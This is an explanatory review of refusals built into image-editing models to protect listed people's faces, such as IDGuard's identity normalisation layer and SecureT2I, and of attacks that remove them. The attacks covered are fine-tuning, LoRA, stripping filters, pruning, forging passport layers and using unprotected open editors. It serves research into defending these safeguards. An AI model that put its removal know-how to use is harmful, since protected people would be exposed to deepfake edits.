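# Can fine-tuning remove an image model's built-in refusal to edit protected people?

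## What does it mean to build a refusal to edit certain people into an image model?

Image-editing models take a photograph and a request, such as "add glasses" or "make her smile", and return an altered photograph. They work on almost any face, so a stranger can use a portrait of a politician or a neighbour to put that person into a scene that never happened. *IDGuard* (Dai et al., 2024) proposes a countermeasure for developers, in which the model keeps its normal abilities but rejects every photo that shows someone on a list, such as a national leader. Papers on the subject call the people on such a list "persons of interest", or POI. A plainer term is "protected person", meaning someone whose face the developer has made the model refuse to edit or generate.

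A refusal of this kind is an embedded safeguard, because it is built into the model's own weights or layers and not into a separate program around it. The difference matters most for models with open weights, meaning parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. Anyone who downloads such a model gets both the refusal and the means to change it.

### How the models turn an input into a picture

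A neural network takes in numbers, such as the pixel values of a photo, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them on. A large image model has billions of weights. Training finds good values for them. A program compares the network's output with the desired output, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times.

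Text-to-image diffusion models learn by repairing spoiled pictures. Das, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Replacement Techniques Really Erase Unacceptable Concepts?*, set out the procedure. Training starts from a clean picture x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

ᾱ_t starts close to 1 and falls towards 0 as the step t rises, so the picture gradually turns into noise. The network receives the noisy picture, the step number and a numerical version of the caption, and predicts the noise ε. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts a little of the predicted noise, and repeats until an image remains. The prompt guides this process through cross-attention layers, which let each region of the picture use information from the text. Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open models, does all this on a compressed version of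 the image and expands the result at the end.

Some newer generators are flow-based models, which learn a deterministic path from noise to picture. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) surveys these models. Some newer generators also use a transformer, the architecture behind chatbots, as the main network.

To edit a user's photo, an image model needs a way to take it in. One way is inversion, in which the program works out which noise would lead back to the photo, then removes that noise again, guided by an editing prompt. Another is to add an image encoder, a network that condenses the photo into a list of numbers. In the portrait generators that Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) study in *IREU*, these numbers tie the face to the photo, while the text prompt determines the rest of the scene.

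A face-swap model takes the face from a source photo and the pose, lighting and setting from a target photo. It extracts the source person's identity as numbers and redraws the target photo with that identity. *NullSwap* (2025) and *ID-Eraser* (2026) both treat the person in the source photo, whose face ends up in somebody else's scene, as the one harmed. A face-swap model that refuses to edit certain people therefore has to check at least the source photo.

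### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Most people do it to get a certain drawing style or better pictures of their own products, without meaning to weaken a safeguard. It can change all of a model's parameters or only some. In *PIU*, Hernandez Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026) made a face generator stop producing a chosen person by fine-tuning just 4.29% of its parameters.

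LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a variant of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. For example, a weight matrix W with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million numbers. LoRA adds the product of a 1,000 by 8 matrix B and an 8 by 1,000 matrix A, so the layer computes with W + BA. Training has to find only 16,000 numbers, which the user can store in a small separate file. Because the model's behaviour depends on the sum, a safeguard that relies on particular values in W can stop working even though W has not changed.

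### How a model can tell who is in a photo

Two photos of the same person may differ in nearly every pixel, so comparing pixels is a poor way to identify someone. Face-recognition networks instead compute a list of numbers from each face, called an identity embedding. These embeddings are close together for photos of the same person and far apart for photos of different people. ArcFace, the recognition network used in several of the papers here, produces 512 numbers per face.

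The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The dot product a · b multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results; ‖a‖ is the length of a. A similarity of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means no resemblance by this measure. Suppose embeddings had three numbers instead of 512 and the developer had stored (3, 4, 0) for a protected person. A user submits a photo with the embedding (4, 4, 2). The dot product is 28 and the lengths are 5 and 6, so the similarity is 28/30, or 0.93. A photo of someone else has the embedding (2, −1, 2), which gives a dot product of 2, a length of 3 and a similarity of 2/15, or 0.13. If the threshold were 0.5, a figure invented for this example, the model would refuse to edit the first photo but would edit the second.

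If the protected person appears in profile under bad light, the photo's embedding might be (0, 3, 4). The similarity is then 12/25, or 0.48, which is below the threshold, so the edit is allowed. The developer could lower the threshold to 0.4 to block it, but this would also block edits to photos of more people who merely look similar. Every refusal based on an explicit threshold involves this trade-off.

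Face similarity scores can fall near the middle of the scale. *NullEdit* (2026) took 50 people from each of two face collections and ran 12 ordinary edits on a photo of each, covering expressions, local features and backgrounds. With the editor Step1X-Edit, the average ArcFace similarity score was 0.455 for one collection and 0.488 for the other, so a check at 0.5 on the finished picture would miss many edits of a protected person. Checking the photo before editing seems better, because the editor has not yet changed the face.

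### Three places to put the protection

A photograph can itself be protected with a cloak, a faint alteration made before publication that disrupts later editing. The person depicted, or someone acting for them, has to add the cloak before the picture is released. As Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of such methods, the owner loses control of the picture at that point, and whoever misuses it controls what happens next, including any attempt to remove the cloak. Shi and colleagues raise the more basic objection that cloaking works only if every photo of the person is cloaked, which nobody can ensure when old pictures already circulate and others can take new ones in secret.

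The developer, or the company that runs the service, can instead put a filter around the model. One such filter, Das and colleagues' *AntiMirror*, cuts the face out of the finished picture and runs a detector for listed celebrities. If the detector finds one, the filter reshapes features such as the nose, lips and eyes and blends the new face back into the scene. Das and colleagues preferred this to blocking the picture because a user may have triggered the detector by accident. In their test with six celebrities, a separate recognition program identified the person at a rate of at least 0.97 without the filter and at most 0.23 with it. That is a good result for a service that the developer controls, but the filter is separate from the model, so someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can leave the filter out.

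The remaining place for a safeguard is the model itself, where only the developer can build one in before release. The protected person does not need to treat any photos, and in principle the protection covers pictures the developer has never seen. *IDGuard* takes this approach. Shi and colleagues also cite the right to erasure in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as a legal reason for placing the duty on the model's owner. Their experiments do not address the legal question of whether that right extends to a model's ability to depict someone.

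### Refusing a face and forgetting a name

A second method, concept erasure, has a different aim. Also called unlearning, it changes a trained generator so that it no longer produces a named person, style or object. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) describes the usual approach, in which researchers choose a target such as "The Batman" and a generic anchor such as "a character", then train the model to treat a request for the target like a request for the anchor.

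Methods for removing a person from an image model usually target the person's name. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) is typical. The training data consist of 64 images made from prompts containing a celebrity's name, each paired with a version in which "a man" or "a woman" replaces the name. The test uses 64 other prompts containing the name and counts how often a celebrity detector still recognises the person. Shivam and Adjeroh (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, use 4,000 prompts about 100 celebrities and also intervene in the part of the system that reads text. A good score in such tests means that the model no longer draws the person on request. It is little evidence of what happens when a user supplies a photo, because the photo already contains the likeness and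 the model only has to preserve it.

Das and colleagues tested this by applying three erasure methods (Moderator, UCE and MACE) to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and giving the altered models pictures of six celebrities whom the methods were supposed to have erased. Each model turned the picture into noise and rebuilt it. The detector's scores for the rebuilt faces ranged from 0.86 to 1.00, compared with 0.84 to 0.94 for the model without erasure, and were higher after erasure in 16 of the 18 pairings of person and method. These results give no sign that erasure hindered the models in rebuilding the faces. They don't establish that erasure raises the scores, though, because the baseline scores range from 0.97 to 1.00 in another of the paper's comparisons.

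Their conjectured explanation is that the methods rely too heavily on the text prompt. UCE and MACE alter the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image, and the prompt in this experiment was empty. The finding is limited because the model is old and, with an empty prompt, the experiment tested only rebuilding a picture, which is simpler than editing it. Das and colleagues go further and conclude that the methods never erased the people at all, which does not quite follow. An editor can handle the face of a private individual who never appeared in its training data, so rebuilding a face from a photo does not prove that the model retains knowledge of the person. Either way, completely erasing a person's name from a model does not ensure their protection, because the model may still be able to edit their face.

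A refusal therefore has to recognise a person in a photo that the user supplies, which name-based erasure never attempts. Some methods labelled as unlearning do work from the face. The generator in *PIU* takes an ArcFace embedding in place of a name, and Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues note that prompt-based erasure does not carry over to it directly. Their method makes the forgotten person's embedding produce another person's face. Shi and colleagues retrain only the encoder that reads the photo. After they had erased one person, the similarity between the supplied face and the generated face was 0.01 for that person, 0.15 for photos of the same person that were not used in training, and 0.55 for other people. In practice this comes close to an embedded safeguard, except that the user gets a picture of somebody else instead of a refusal. Whether a method can stop an edit depends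 more on whether it responds to a face or a name than on what the method is called.

### What counts as a removal attack

A removal attack changes the model itself so that a built-in safeguard stops working but the model stays useful. Fine-tuning is the obvious way to do this, and LoRA also counts because the matrices it adds change what the model computes.

Tricking an unaltered model is different from removing its refusal. An attacker might doctor a photo of a protected person until its embedding no longer matches the stored one, but the weights stay as the developer made them, and the refusal still works for the next photo. *Robust Secure Swap* (Dai, Fei and colleagues, 2025) builds a safeguard into a face-swap model and tests it separately against image-level and model-level attacks, considering both online and offline use. The distinction matters because the attacks need different access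 and have different consequences. Anyone who can upload a picture to a website can try a doctored photo, but they have to prepare each photo anew. A removal attack requires the weights, but once it succeeds it works for every later photo, and the attacker can pass the altered model on to people who could not have made it themselves.

A removal attack succeeds only if the model stays useful, because overwriting the weights with random numbers would also end the refusal, along with everything else the model can do. A test of such an attack therefore has to report both how often the altered model edits protected people and how well it still edits everybody else.

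## How does a normalisation layer make an editing model refuse a protected person?

*IDGuard* adds one normalisation layer to an existing face editor. The layer rescales and shifts the signals passing through the network. Such layers are common in image networks and normally apply the same scale and shift to every input. In *IDGuard*, the scale and shift depend on the person's identity, so the same network can edit an ordinary person's photo but fail to edit a president's.

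### What the layer computes

As a signal passes through many layers, its values can drift out of the range in which training works well. A normalisation layer brings them back. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Passport-aware Normalization for Deep Model Protection*, give one formula that covers the common types:

output = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

Here x is the incoming signal, μ is its mean and σ is its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. Subtracting μ and dividing by σ removes the signal's original mean and spread. The scale γ and the shift β then set new ones. Training adjusts γ and β along with the network's other weights.

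Suppose the signal is the four values 3, 9, 11 and 17. Their mean is 10 and their standard deviation is 5, so the normalised values are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. If γ is 5 and β is 10, the layer returns the original four values. In a real network the signal has many channels, each of which maps where some visual feature occurs, and each channel has its own scale and shift. A layer with 64 channels therefore has only 128 of these numbers, compared with the millions of weights around it. They still have a large influence, because the later layers were trained on signals with a certain level and spread.

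Types of normalisation layer differ mainly in where they get μ and σ. Batch normalisation uses averages saved during training, while group normalisation computes both values from each input. This difference caused serious problems for an early attempt to use normalisation layers as a lock.

### Passport layers

The early attempt dealt with stolen models rather than faces. Companies that train expensive networks can hide watermarks in them to prove ownership if somebody copies them. Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *[Extended version] Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, showed that a thief can leave the stolen network unchanged and search for a second watermark that also passes the check. The search took about 50 seconds for one kind of watermark and 100 seconds for another, or 2.5% and 5% of the time needed to train the network. All the forgeries passed the check, so owner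 and thief could both present a valid watermark. Fan and colleagues call this an ambiguity attack.

They also tested whether the genuine watermarks survived fine-tuning for a different task. A watermark written into the weights remained fully detectable, but when the watermark consisted of trained responses to special pictures, the network gave the expected response to only 25% of those pictures after fine-tuning on one new task and 43.6% after fine-tuning on another. The new tasks had different categories, which makes this a harsh test of learned responses. It's an early example of fine-tuning unintentionally weakening a built-in behaviour.

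Fan and colleagues proved that forgery is always possible if the network performs equally well whatever watermark someone presents. Their remedy was to make its performance depend on a secret input, which they called a passport. As Zhang and colleagues restate the design, a program runs the passport through the weights of the preceding layer and averages the result to one number per channel. These numbers become the scale and shift:

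γ = average(W ∗ p_γ), β = average(W ∗ p_β)

W stands for the preceding layer's weights, p_γ and p_β are the two parts of the passport, and ∗ is convolution, which slides the weights across a picture. The genuine passport gives the scale and shift used in training, while a forged one gives different values and so lowers the network's accuracy.

The lock reduced accuracy for ordinary users. Zhang and colleagues ran the publicly released code on ResNet-18, a standard recognition network, with a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. The unprotected network classified 76.60% of the pictures correctly. The passport design required group normalisation, and switching to it reduced accuracy to 72.43% even without passports. With passport layers added, the version for users reached 67.19%. When the team kept batch normalisation instead, accuracy fell to 1.90%, barely better than guessing. They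 attribute this to signals having very different means and spreads with and without a passport, so a single set of saved averages cannot work for both.

Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the layer two branches:

- without a passport: output = γ₀ · (x − μ₀) / σ₀ + β₀
- with a passport p: output = γ₁(p) · (x − μ₁) / σ₁ + β₁(p)

The branches share the rest of the network but keep separate averages. Users receive the first branch, while the owner keeps the second secret and adds it back only in a dispute. Accuracy for users rose to 74.40%. These comparisons come from the designers of the rival method, but a mismatch in one type of layer lowered accuracy by over 70 percentage points, which is strong evidence that these layers matter a great deal.

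This research later moved from proving ownership to controlling who can use a model, which the title of *CHIP* (2025) calls "active usage control". Both rely on the idea that a few layer parameters can determine whether an otherwise intact network works. With a passport, the network performs well only when given the right input. A model that refuses to edit protected people must do the opposite, working for almost everybody and failing for a few.

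### A face in place of the passport

Conditional normalisation is the general name for a layer whose scale and shift depend on some further input. If that input is the identity of a person, the formula becomes:

output = γ(identity) · (x − μ) / σ + β(identity)

The table continues the example with the values 3, 9, 11 and 17. Its scales and shifts are invented for illustration.

| Person in the photo | Scale γ | Shift β | Signal after the layer |
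|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person | 5 | 10 | 3, 9, 11, 17 |
| Protected person, signal flattened | 0 | 10 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Protected person, signal displaced | −5 | 40 | 47, 41, 39, 33 |

For the ordinary person, the later layers receive the kind of signal they were trained on and carry out the edit. A scale of zero removes every difference between the four values. If this happens in all channels, and no other route carries the picture past the layer, no information from the photo reaches the later layers. In the last row, the differences survive, but the high and low values are swapped and all lie far above the usual range. The later layers were not trained on such a signal, so their output is likely to be useless.

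*IDGuard* needs two further parts to supply the identity. The ID Extractor identifies the person in the submitted photo. The ID Encoder, a transformer, converts the extracted identities of protected people into parameters of the added layer, which its designers, Dai, Fei and Huang, call the ID Normalization Layer. Such a layer outputs numbers and cannot display an error message, so the model has to reject a protected face by producing a picture that is useless as an edit, unless other software intercepts it.

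*ID-Guard* (Qu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), spelled with a hyphen, is easy to confuse with another name in this field. It presents a cloak for photographs and does not change the editing model.

The developer can use *IDGuard* to protect several people at once and can add others once the model is in use, without retraining it. For example, a list of protected national leaders can be updated after an election while the model stays the same. The encoder must therefore have learned a general relation between identities and layer parameters that also holds for people added later, rather than just learning to make the network fail on a fixed set of faces. A transformer suits this task because it can take in a varying number of entries and relate them to one another.

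Dai, Fei and Huang report that *IDGuard* protected 100% of the protected people's photos in their tests, including photos absent from the training data. They also report 100% protection after moving the method to other face editors. The first result doesn't by itself show how well the method handles people added to the list later, because recognising a new photo of somebody already on the list is easier than handling a new person.

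A learned encoder also has a trade-off between missed faces and false refusals. Neural networks of this kind are continuous functions, so a small change in the identity embedding produces a small change in the scale and shift, and there must be faces for which the layer only partly spoils the signal. Suppose the scale falls evenly from 5 to 0 as similarity to a protected person rises from 0.3 to 0.6, which is again an invented rule. A photo of a protected person in profile and bad light, with a similarity of 0.48, would get a scale of 2. With the shift still at 10, the four values would become 7.2, 9.6, 10.4 and 12.8. Their differences are 40% of the normal size, and the later layers might still produce a faint or distorted edit. An unrelated person with the same similarity would get the same spoiled result. Training can make the transition steeper, which leaves fewer faces in between, but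 a very steep transition is effectively a threshold again.

### Secure Swap

The same three researchers, now with Chip Hong Chang (Dai et al.), applied the idea to face swapping by building an ID Passport layer into a face-swap model. The resulting model, Secure Swap, redacts the faces of protected people and swaps everyone else's. It adds an invisible watermark to the swaps so that investigators can trace them. As its name suggests, the layer resembles a passport layer in which the identity of a face replaces the owner's secret.

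Face-swap models are well suited to such a layer because they already extract the source person's identity to perform the swap. A refusal layer can in principle use that signal instead of a separate recogniser. An editor that adds glasses doesn't need to identify the person in the photo, so *IDGuard* has to add its own ID Extractor.

In most such models, an encoder is supposed to remove the target person's identity from the target photo and preserve everything else, including hair, expression and gaze. The separation is imperfect. *Reinforced Disentanglement for Face Swapping without Skip Connection* (2023) gives examples in which the outline of the target's face is clearly visible in the finished swap. A refusal that checked only the source photo would therefore still allow traces of a protected person from the target photo to appear in the swap. That is less serious than putting the person's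 whole face into an invented scene, but a developer who promises that nobody can use a protected face at all would have to check both photos.

Dai and colleagues report a 100% success rate in protecting the listed people. They leave adapting the method to the latest image-generation tools for future work.

### Refusal through training alone

Diffusion models can learn to treat some photos differently without an added layer. In *SecureT2I*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the existing weights of three diffusion-based editors, DiffusionCLIP, Asyrp and EffDiff. They decided against an external detector because users of a public model can bypass one.

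Their method divides photos into a permitted set and a forbidden set. For a permitted photo, the model should produce the same edit as before. For a forbidden photo, it should ignore the request and return a blurred version of the original. If f is the model during fine-tuning, f₀ the original model, x a photo and p the editing prompt, the quantity to minimise is:

L = λ_forbid · Σ |f(x, p) − blur(x)| + λ_permit · Σ |f(x, p) − f₀(x, p)|

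The first sum covers the forbidden photos and the second covers the permitted ones. The vertical bars stand for the average difference per pixel. The two λ values set the relative importance of refusing and editing, which Wu and colleagues weighted equally. The original model's output is the target for every permitted photo, so nobody has to prepare correct edits by hand.

The blurred target is the main novelty. Earlier unlearning methods push the output as far as possible from the correct picture, or train the model towards random noise or unrelated permitted pictures. Wu and colleagues argue that a blurred target lacks the fine detail that local edits depend on, but is close enough to the photo to keep training stable. They argue that training towards noise changes the weights erratically and damages the editor for everyone.

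They took 100 pictures from each of three collections (celebrity faces, bedrooms and churches) and fine-tuned the editors for 15 rounds. For comparison, they also included a model retrained on permitted photos only. They judged the pictures with three automatic measures. FID compares the statistics of two sets of pictures, and is lower when the sets are more alike. The Inception Score is higher for sets of clear and varied pictures. CLIP similarity compares the content of two pictures. The combined scores average all three measures after rescaling. The table gives the results for faces with DiffusionCLIP, and higher combined scores are meant to be better in both columns.

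| Training for forbidden photos | FID, permitted photos | Combined score, permitted | Combined score, forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (retrained on permitted photos) | 135.0 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Away from the correct picture | 456.3 | −0.18 | −0.67 |
| Towards random noise | 423.6 | −0.30 | −0.32 |
| Towards permitted pictures | 406.9 | −0.18 | −0.31 |
| Towards a blurred copy | 210.7 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

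With the blurred target, the FID for permitted photos stayed close to the original editor's 194.1, whereas each of the older methods more than doubled it. The degree of blurring matters. Wu and colleagues shrank each forbidden photo to 16 by 16 pixels and enlarged it again. When they shrank the photos to 8 by 8 pixels instead, the FID for permitted photos rose to 412.1, about as bad as with the older methods.

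The argument about noise holds less generally than this table suggests, because whether noise damages an editor evidently depends on the editor. With Asyrp and the same collection of faces, training towards noise and training towards a blurred copy both gave a combined score of 0.58 for permitted photos. Their scores for forbidden photos were also close, at 0.22 and 0.27.

The evidence that the method blocks edits is much weaker. The natural comparison is the model retrained on permitted photos, because Wu and colleagues say it fails to prevent unauthorised edits. It scores 0.11 on forbidden photos, and the new method scores 0.16. This small lead comes entirely from the Inception Score. By FID, the retrained model's pictures are slightly closer to the blurred targets, at 401.3 compared with 413.4.

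The stated definition of the combined score also conflicts with some of the published results. Wu and colleagues define the score so that, for forbidden photos, high CLIP similarity to the blurred target counts against a method, on the grounds that low similarity shows a loss of content. But on pictures held back from training, the published scores match the raw figures only if high similarity counts in a method's favour. Under the stated definition, their method would score about −0.18 for forbidden faces instead of the published 0.16, below the retrained model's 0.00. Counting similarity in favour is arguably more sensible, since the model is supposed to return a blurred copy, and it would widen the method's lead in the table above. But a result that changes with the sign of one term is poor evidence of a refusal. None of the three measures records whether the requested beard appeared,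 or whether a viewer or a face-recognition program could still identify the person.

A more basic difference from *IDGuard* is that the forbidden set consists of pictures, and Wu and colleagues do not describe sorting the faces by person. The training objective does not link different photos of the same protected person, and the method works the same way on churches and bedrooms. This may be enough for an artist who wants to protect particular works, but a politician would need the model to refuse future photos, and the held-back test cannot show that it would. That test used a tenth of an already small set of pictures, so few that the Inception Score was 1.00 for every method and dropped out of the comparison.

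A developer could adapt the objective by filling the forbidden set with many photos of each protected person, then test the model on new photos of the same people. Adding a person to the list would still require more fine-tuning, because the list is part of the training. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not defend the method against deliberately altered inputs or study how rewording a prompt affects the refusal. They also do not report testing whether further fine-tuning would undo what the model learned in the first 15 rounds.

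## What can someone who holds the model do to remove the refusal, and at what cost?

Wu and colleagues left open whether further fine-tuning would undo the refusal they trained into their editors. For any embedded safeguard, the answer depends first on how much control an attacker has over the model's weights. Someone who uses an editor through a website can send it photos and prompts but cannot change its weights. A customer of a fine-tuning service influences the weights indirectly, by choosing the pictures the provider trains the model on. Someone who has downloaded the weights can change any of them.

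| Access | Possible removal attacks | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | None, although a doctored photo may get past the refusal | Filter requests and results, close accounts |
| Fine-tuning through a provider | Fine-tuning, deliberate or accidental | Inspect the training pictures, test the refusal again, filter results |
| The weights themselves | Fine-tuning, taking out or replacing parts, pruning | Enforce the licence |

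Fine-tuning through a provider can remove a model's safeguards by accident. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that offers image generation as a service and fine-tunes its model on harmless pictures to suit a customer. The company may not notice if the safeguards are lost, because the pictures look as good as before. It could catch the problem by testing the refusal after every round of training and withholding any version that fails. A developer who releases the weights can't do this for versions that other people train.

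### Taking out a separate part

The cheapest removal attack works on safeguards that form a distinct part of the system. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *PATRONUS*, write a generator with an output filter as a chain of two functions:

M′ = F ∘ M

The model M makes the picture, and the filter F then passes it on or blocks it. Someone who has the code can remove F and leave M unchanged. This takes no data or training and little expertise, and it does not reduce image quality because F had no part in making the pictures. Improving F does not help against this attacker, because an accurate filter is no harder to remove than a poor one. Filters that check the prompt before generation have the same weakness.

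An embedded layer is harder to remove only if the rest of the network depends on it. *IDGuard* adds its layer and its ID Extractor to an existing editor. If the editor's other weights stayed unchanged, removing the additions would restore the original editor, and the attack would be nearly as easy as dropping a filter. If the developer trains the surrounding weights together with the new layer, they adapt to its scale and shift, and removing it may spoil all edits. Zhang and colleagues saw accuracy collapse when a normalisation layer used the wrong averages, which suggests how bad the damage could be.

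The attacker then has to know the design well enough to find the layer, and needs data and computing power to repair the damage from removing it. Keeping the design secret offers little protection, because users need the code to run the model, and the code normally shows where each layer is.

### Fine-tuning on chosen data

Some developers train the model itself to avoid certain content, which Li and colleagues call model alignment. This safeguard has no separate part to remove, but it lies in the same parameters that produce every other picture, and anyone who has the weights can train them further. According to Li and colleagues, fine-tuning on a small number of unsafe images easily corrupts an aligned model.

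Li and colleagues fine-tuned models protected by ESD and SafeGen, two methods that suppress sexual images, on 200 captioned pictures of the suppressed kind. They then used CLIP scores to measure how closely the models' pictures matched prompts for sexual content. An entirely black picture scores about 16. The ESD model reached 32.5 after one training step, and the SafeGen model reached 34.2 within ten. They also write that about a dozen images are enough. Their training set had 200, but the single step on the ESD model probably used only a fraction of them.

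The scores show that the suppressed content came back, but they do not measure how well the altered models handled other requests. It therefore remains unclear whether the attack reduced image quality, or by how much. Fine-tuning on a small, uniform set of pictures can make a model copy their poses and lighting, which an attacker who wants a useful editor has to avoid.

The result may not carry over to protected people, because Li and colleagues tested nudity rather than identities. An attacker targeting a national leader would rarely lack training data, since photographs of leaders are easy to find. The difficulty may be that a list of protected people contains many separate faces, whereas sexual content is a single broad category. Training a model to edit one person again might leave the others protected, or it might remove protection from everyone on the list if every refusal depends on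 the same few weights.

A developer can make this attack require more images and training. Li and colleagues report that their defence withstood attackers with fewer than 2,000 images and 500 training steps, but began to fail beyond that.

### Losing the refusal by accident

Benign fine-tuning requires no knowledge of the safeguard. Alam and colleagues applied it to versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 protected by eleven methods. They used ordinary captioned pictures with no harmful content, then checked whether the models produced more nudity, violence and similar material than before. They fine-tuned each model in three ways: changing all the weights, only the cross-attention layers, or only small LoRA matrices.

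Some protection methods survived fine-tuning much better than others. FMN and AdvUnlearn had the two worst results under all three kinds of fine-tuning, while RECE always came first or second. Six methods held up better under LoRA than under full fine-tuning, four held up worse and one did equally well. But the LoRA runs were shorter, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of LoRA.

Removing a safeguard by full fine-tuning can improve a model's pictures. Alam and colleagues found that image quality, as measured by FID, improved for all eleven models after full fine-tuning, and the match between prompt and picture improved for ten and stayed the same for the other. The model protected by EraseDiff, which had the worst image quality beforehand, gained the most by far. Fine-tuning seems to repair some of the damage that a safeguard does to a model, so a user who judges a model by its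 pictures has good reason to keep the fine-tuned version.

In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of deliberate changes to Stable Diffusion and FLUX models. Some came closer to involving a person's identity, such as changing which politician a model draws as president of the United States. Fine-tuning on unrelated pictures weakened such changes in both versions of Stable Diffusion that they tested.

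In their results on gender stereotypes, the effect varied with the fine-tuning method. For the prompt "CEO", the original model had a gender ratio of 0.88, where 0.5 means equal numbers of men and women, and the edit brought it to 0.50. Full fine-tuning raised it to 0.70. DreamBooth, which teaches a model a particular subject from a few photos, left it at 0.49.

He and colleagues recommend DreamBooth or LoRA for preserving an earlier edit, but their averages over six professions support only DreamBooth. The ratio moved by 0.057 with DreamBooth and by 0.115 with LoRA, exactly as much as with full fine-tuning. DreamBooth's advantage may come partly from the data, since its runs used photos of objects and pets while the others used cartoon-style pictures.

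None of these models had a refusal that recognises faces in a user's photo. Fine-tuning on a portrait studio's own work could plausibly weaken such a refusal in the same way, particularly if it changed the layers that process faces. A separate ID Extractor with fixed weights might still recognise people correctly, but that would not help if the rest of the editor learned to produce good pictures from the spoiled signals.

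### Pruning and replacement parts

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, usually to make it smaller or faster. An attacker could use it to remove the refusal by zeroing the weights that produce it. This takes little computing power compared with training, but the attacker must know in detail which weights those are. If the same weights also contribute to ordinary edits, zeroing them lowers image quality.

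The nearest evidence comes from the reverse case, in which developers prune a model to erase a concept. *Roots Beneath the Cut* (2026) found that an attacker can revive concepts erased this way without any data or retraining. That result undermines pruning as a safeguard, which had seemed attractive because it is fast and needs no training. It does not show whether pruning can remove a refusal built by other means.

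If the model needs a protective part to work, an attacker may be able to train a substitute for that part. The closest parallel is the passport layer, which locks an image classifier so that it works properly only with a secret input, the passport. Zhang and colleagues simulated an attacker who had the model and tried to train a random passport into a working one. The forged passports gave poor accuracy, and Zhang's two-branch design resisted them even better than the older design did.

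Three years later, *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* (2023) reported that an attacker with a small amount of the training data could produce valid substitutes. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the later attacker had data as well as the model. But it does show that a failed attack proves little about a lock's security when the lock's designers chose the attack.

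Forging a passport is only loosely comparable to removing an editor's refusal. The forger wants to prove ownership of a stolen classifier, whereas the removal attacker wants an editor that works on everyone. Removal could be easier, since the protected editor already works on most faces. But a substitute trained on few examples may do well only on similar photos, and a picture has far more detail to get wrong than a classifier's one-word answer.

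### How common fine-tuning has become

These attacks matter more because people who aren't specialists can also fine-tune image models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" by the end of 2024 on Civitai, a website where users share fine-tuned image generators. Almost all were meant to produce realistic pictures of an identifiable person, and 80% were tagged "LoRA". People had downloaded the models nearly 15 million times. The paper looked more closely at about 2,000 such models from Civitai and Hugging Face, another sharing site, and found that 96% depicted women.

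Making one of these models can take as few as 20 photos, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory and about 15 minutes of training, according to model descriptions and tutorials that Hawkins and colleagues collected. These figures come from people who promote the technique, and some of the most popular models used around 200 photos. But the number of models strongly suggests that hobbyists can make them.

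Celebrity models add a person to a generator rather than remove a refusal, but they show that many people have the equipment and motive for removal attacks, and that one person's work can spread widely. The 34,439 models came from 2,804 users, one of whom uploaded 975, and the average model had over 400 downloads. If removal attacks followed the same pattern, a few capable people could supply everyone else.

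Fine-tuning for all purposes is even more common. *IDDM* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 868,000 LoRA models that users trained in one month on RunPod, which rents out computing power. At that scale, a safeguard that benign training weakens would fail in many copies without anyone attacking it.

### Using an editor that never had the refusal

An attacker does not have to remove a refusal if another editor can do the job without one, and powerful open-weight editors already exist. In November 2025, Black Forest Labs (2025) announced FLUX.2 dev, a 32-billion-parameter model that generates and edits images and can combine several input photos. The smaller FLUX.2 klein 4B needs only about 8 GB of graphics memory. Black Forest Labs releases it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits users to modify it, and its guide recommends the base version of klein for fine-tuning.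 FIBO-Edit, with 8 billion parameters, is another open-weight editor.

Black Forest Labs (2026) describes removing known child sexual abuse material from its training data and fine-tuning its models to suppress such material and non-consensual intimate images, including edits of uploaded photos. Licences for its most capable open models require users to run filters. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev* page requires users to share contact details and accept a non-commercial licence and a use policy before they can obtain FLUX.2 dev. According to the model card, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 dev*, outside testers tried to provoke prohibited images with one or more reference photos, and the company did more safety fine-tuning in response. All these measures target kinds of content, and the company's descriptions of them do not mention a list of people whose faces the model must not edit.

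*VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) tested such editors on ordinary portraits with 300 edits, 100 each of general, defamatory and violent. Human raters judged that FLUX.2 carried out 89% of them successfully on unprotected pictures. Even if all 33 failures were defamatory or violent edits, at least 167 of those 200 succeeded. Each edit needed a single source picture and no fine-tuning. FIBO-Edit succeeded on 86% of edits that stayed within the original scene and 59% of those that put the subject into a new one. The people in the pictures were synthetic, for ethical reasons, so the test does not directly measure how the editors treat a famous face.

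The existence of these alternatives puts a ceiling on what a refusal can cost an attacker. If both models are free to obtain, a rational attacker chooses the cheaper way round:

cost imposed by the refusal = the smaller of (cost of removing it) and (loss from using the best unprotected editor)

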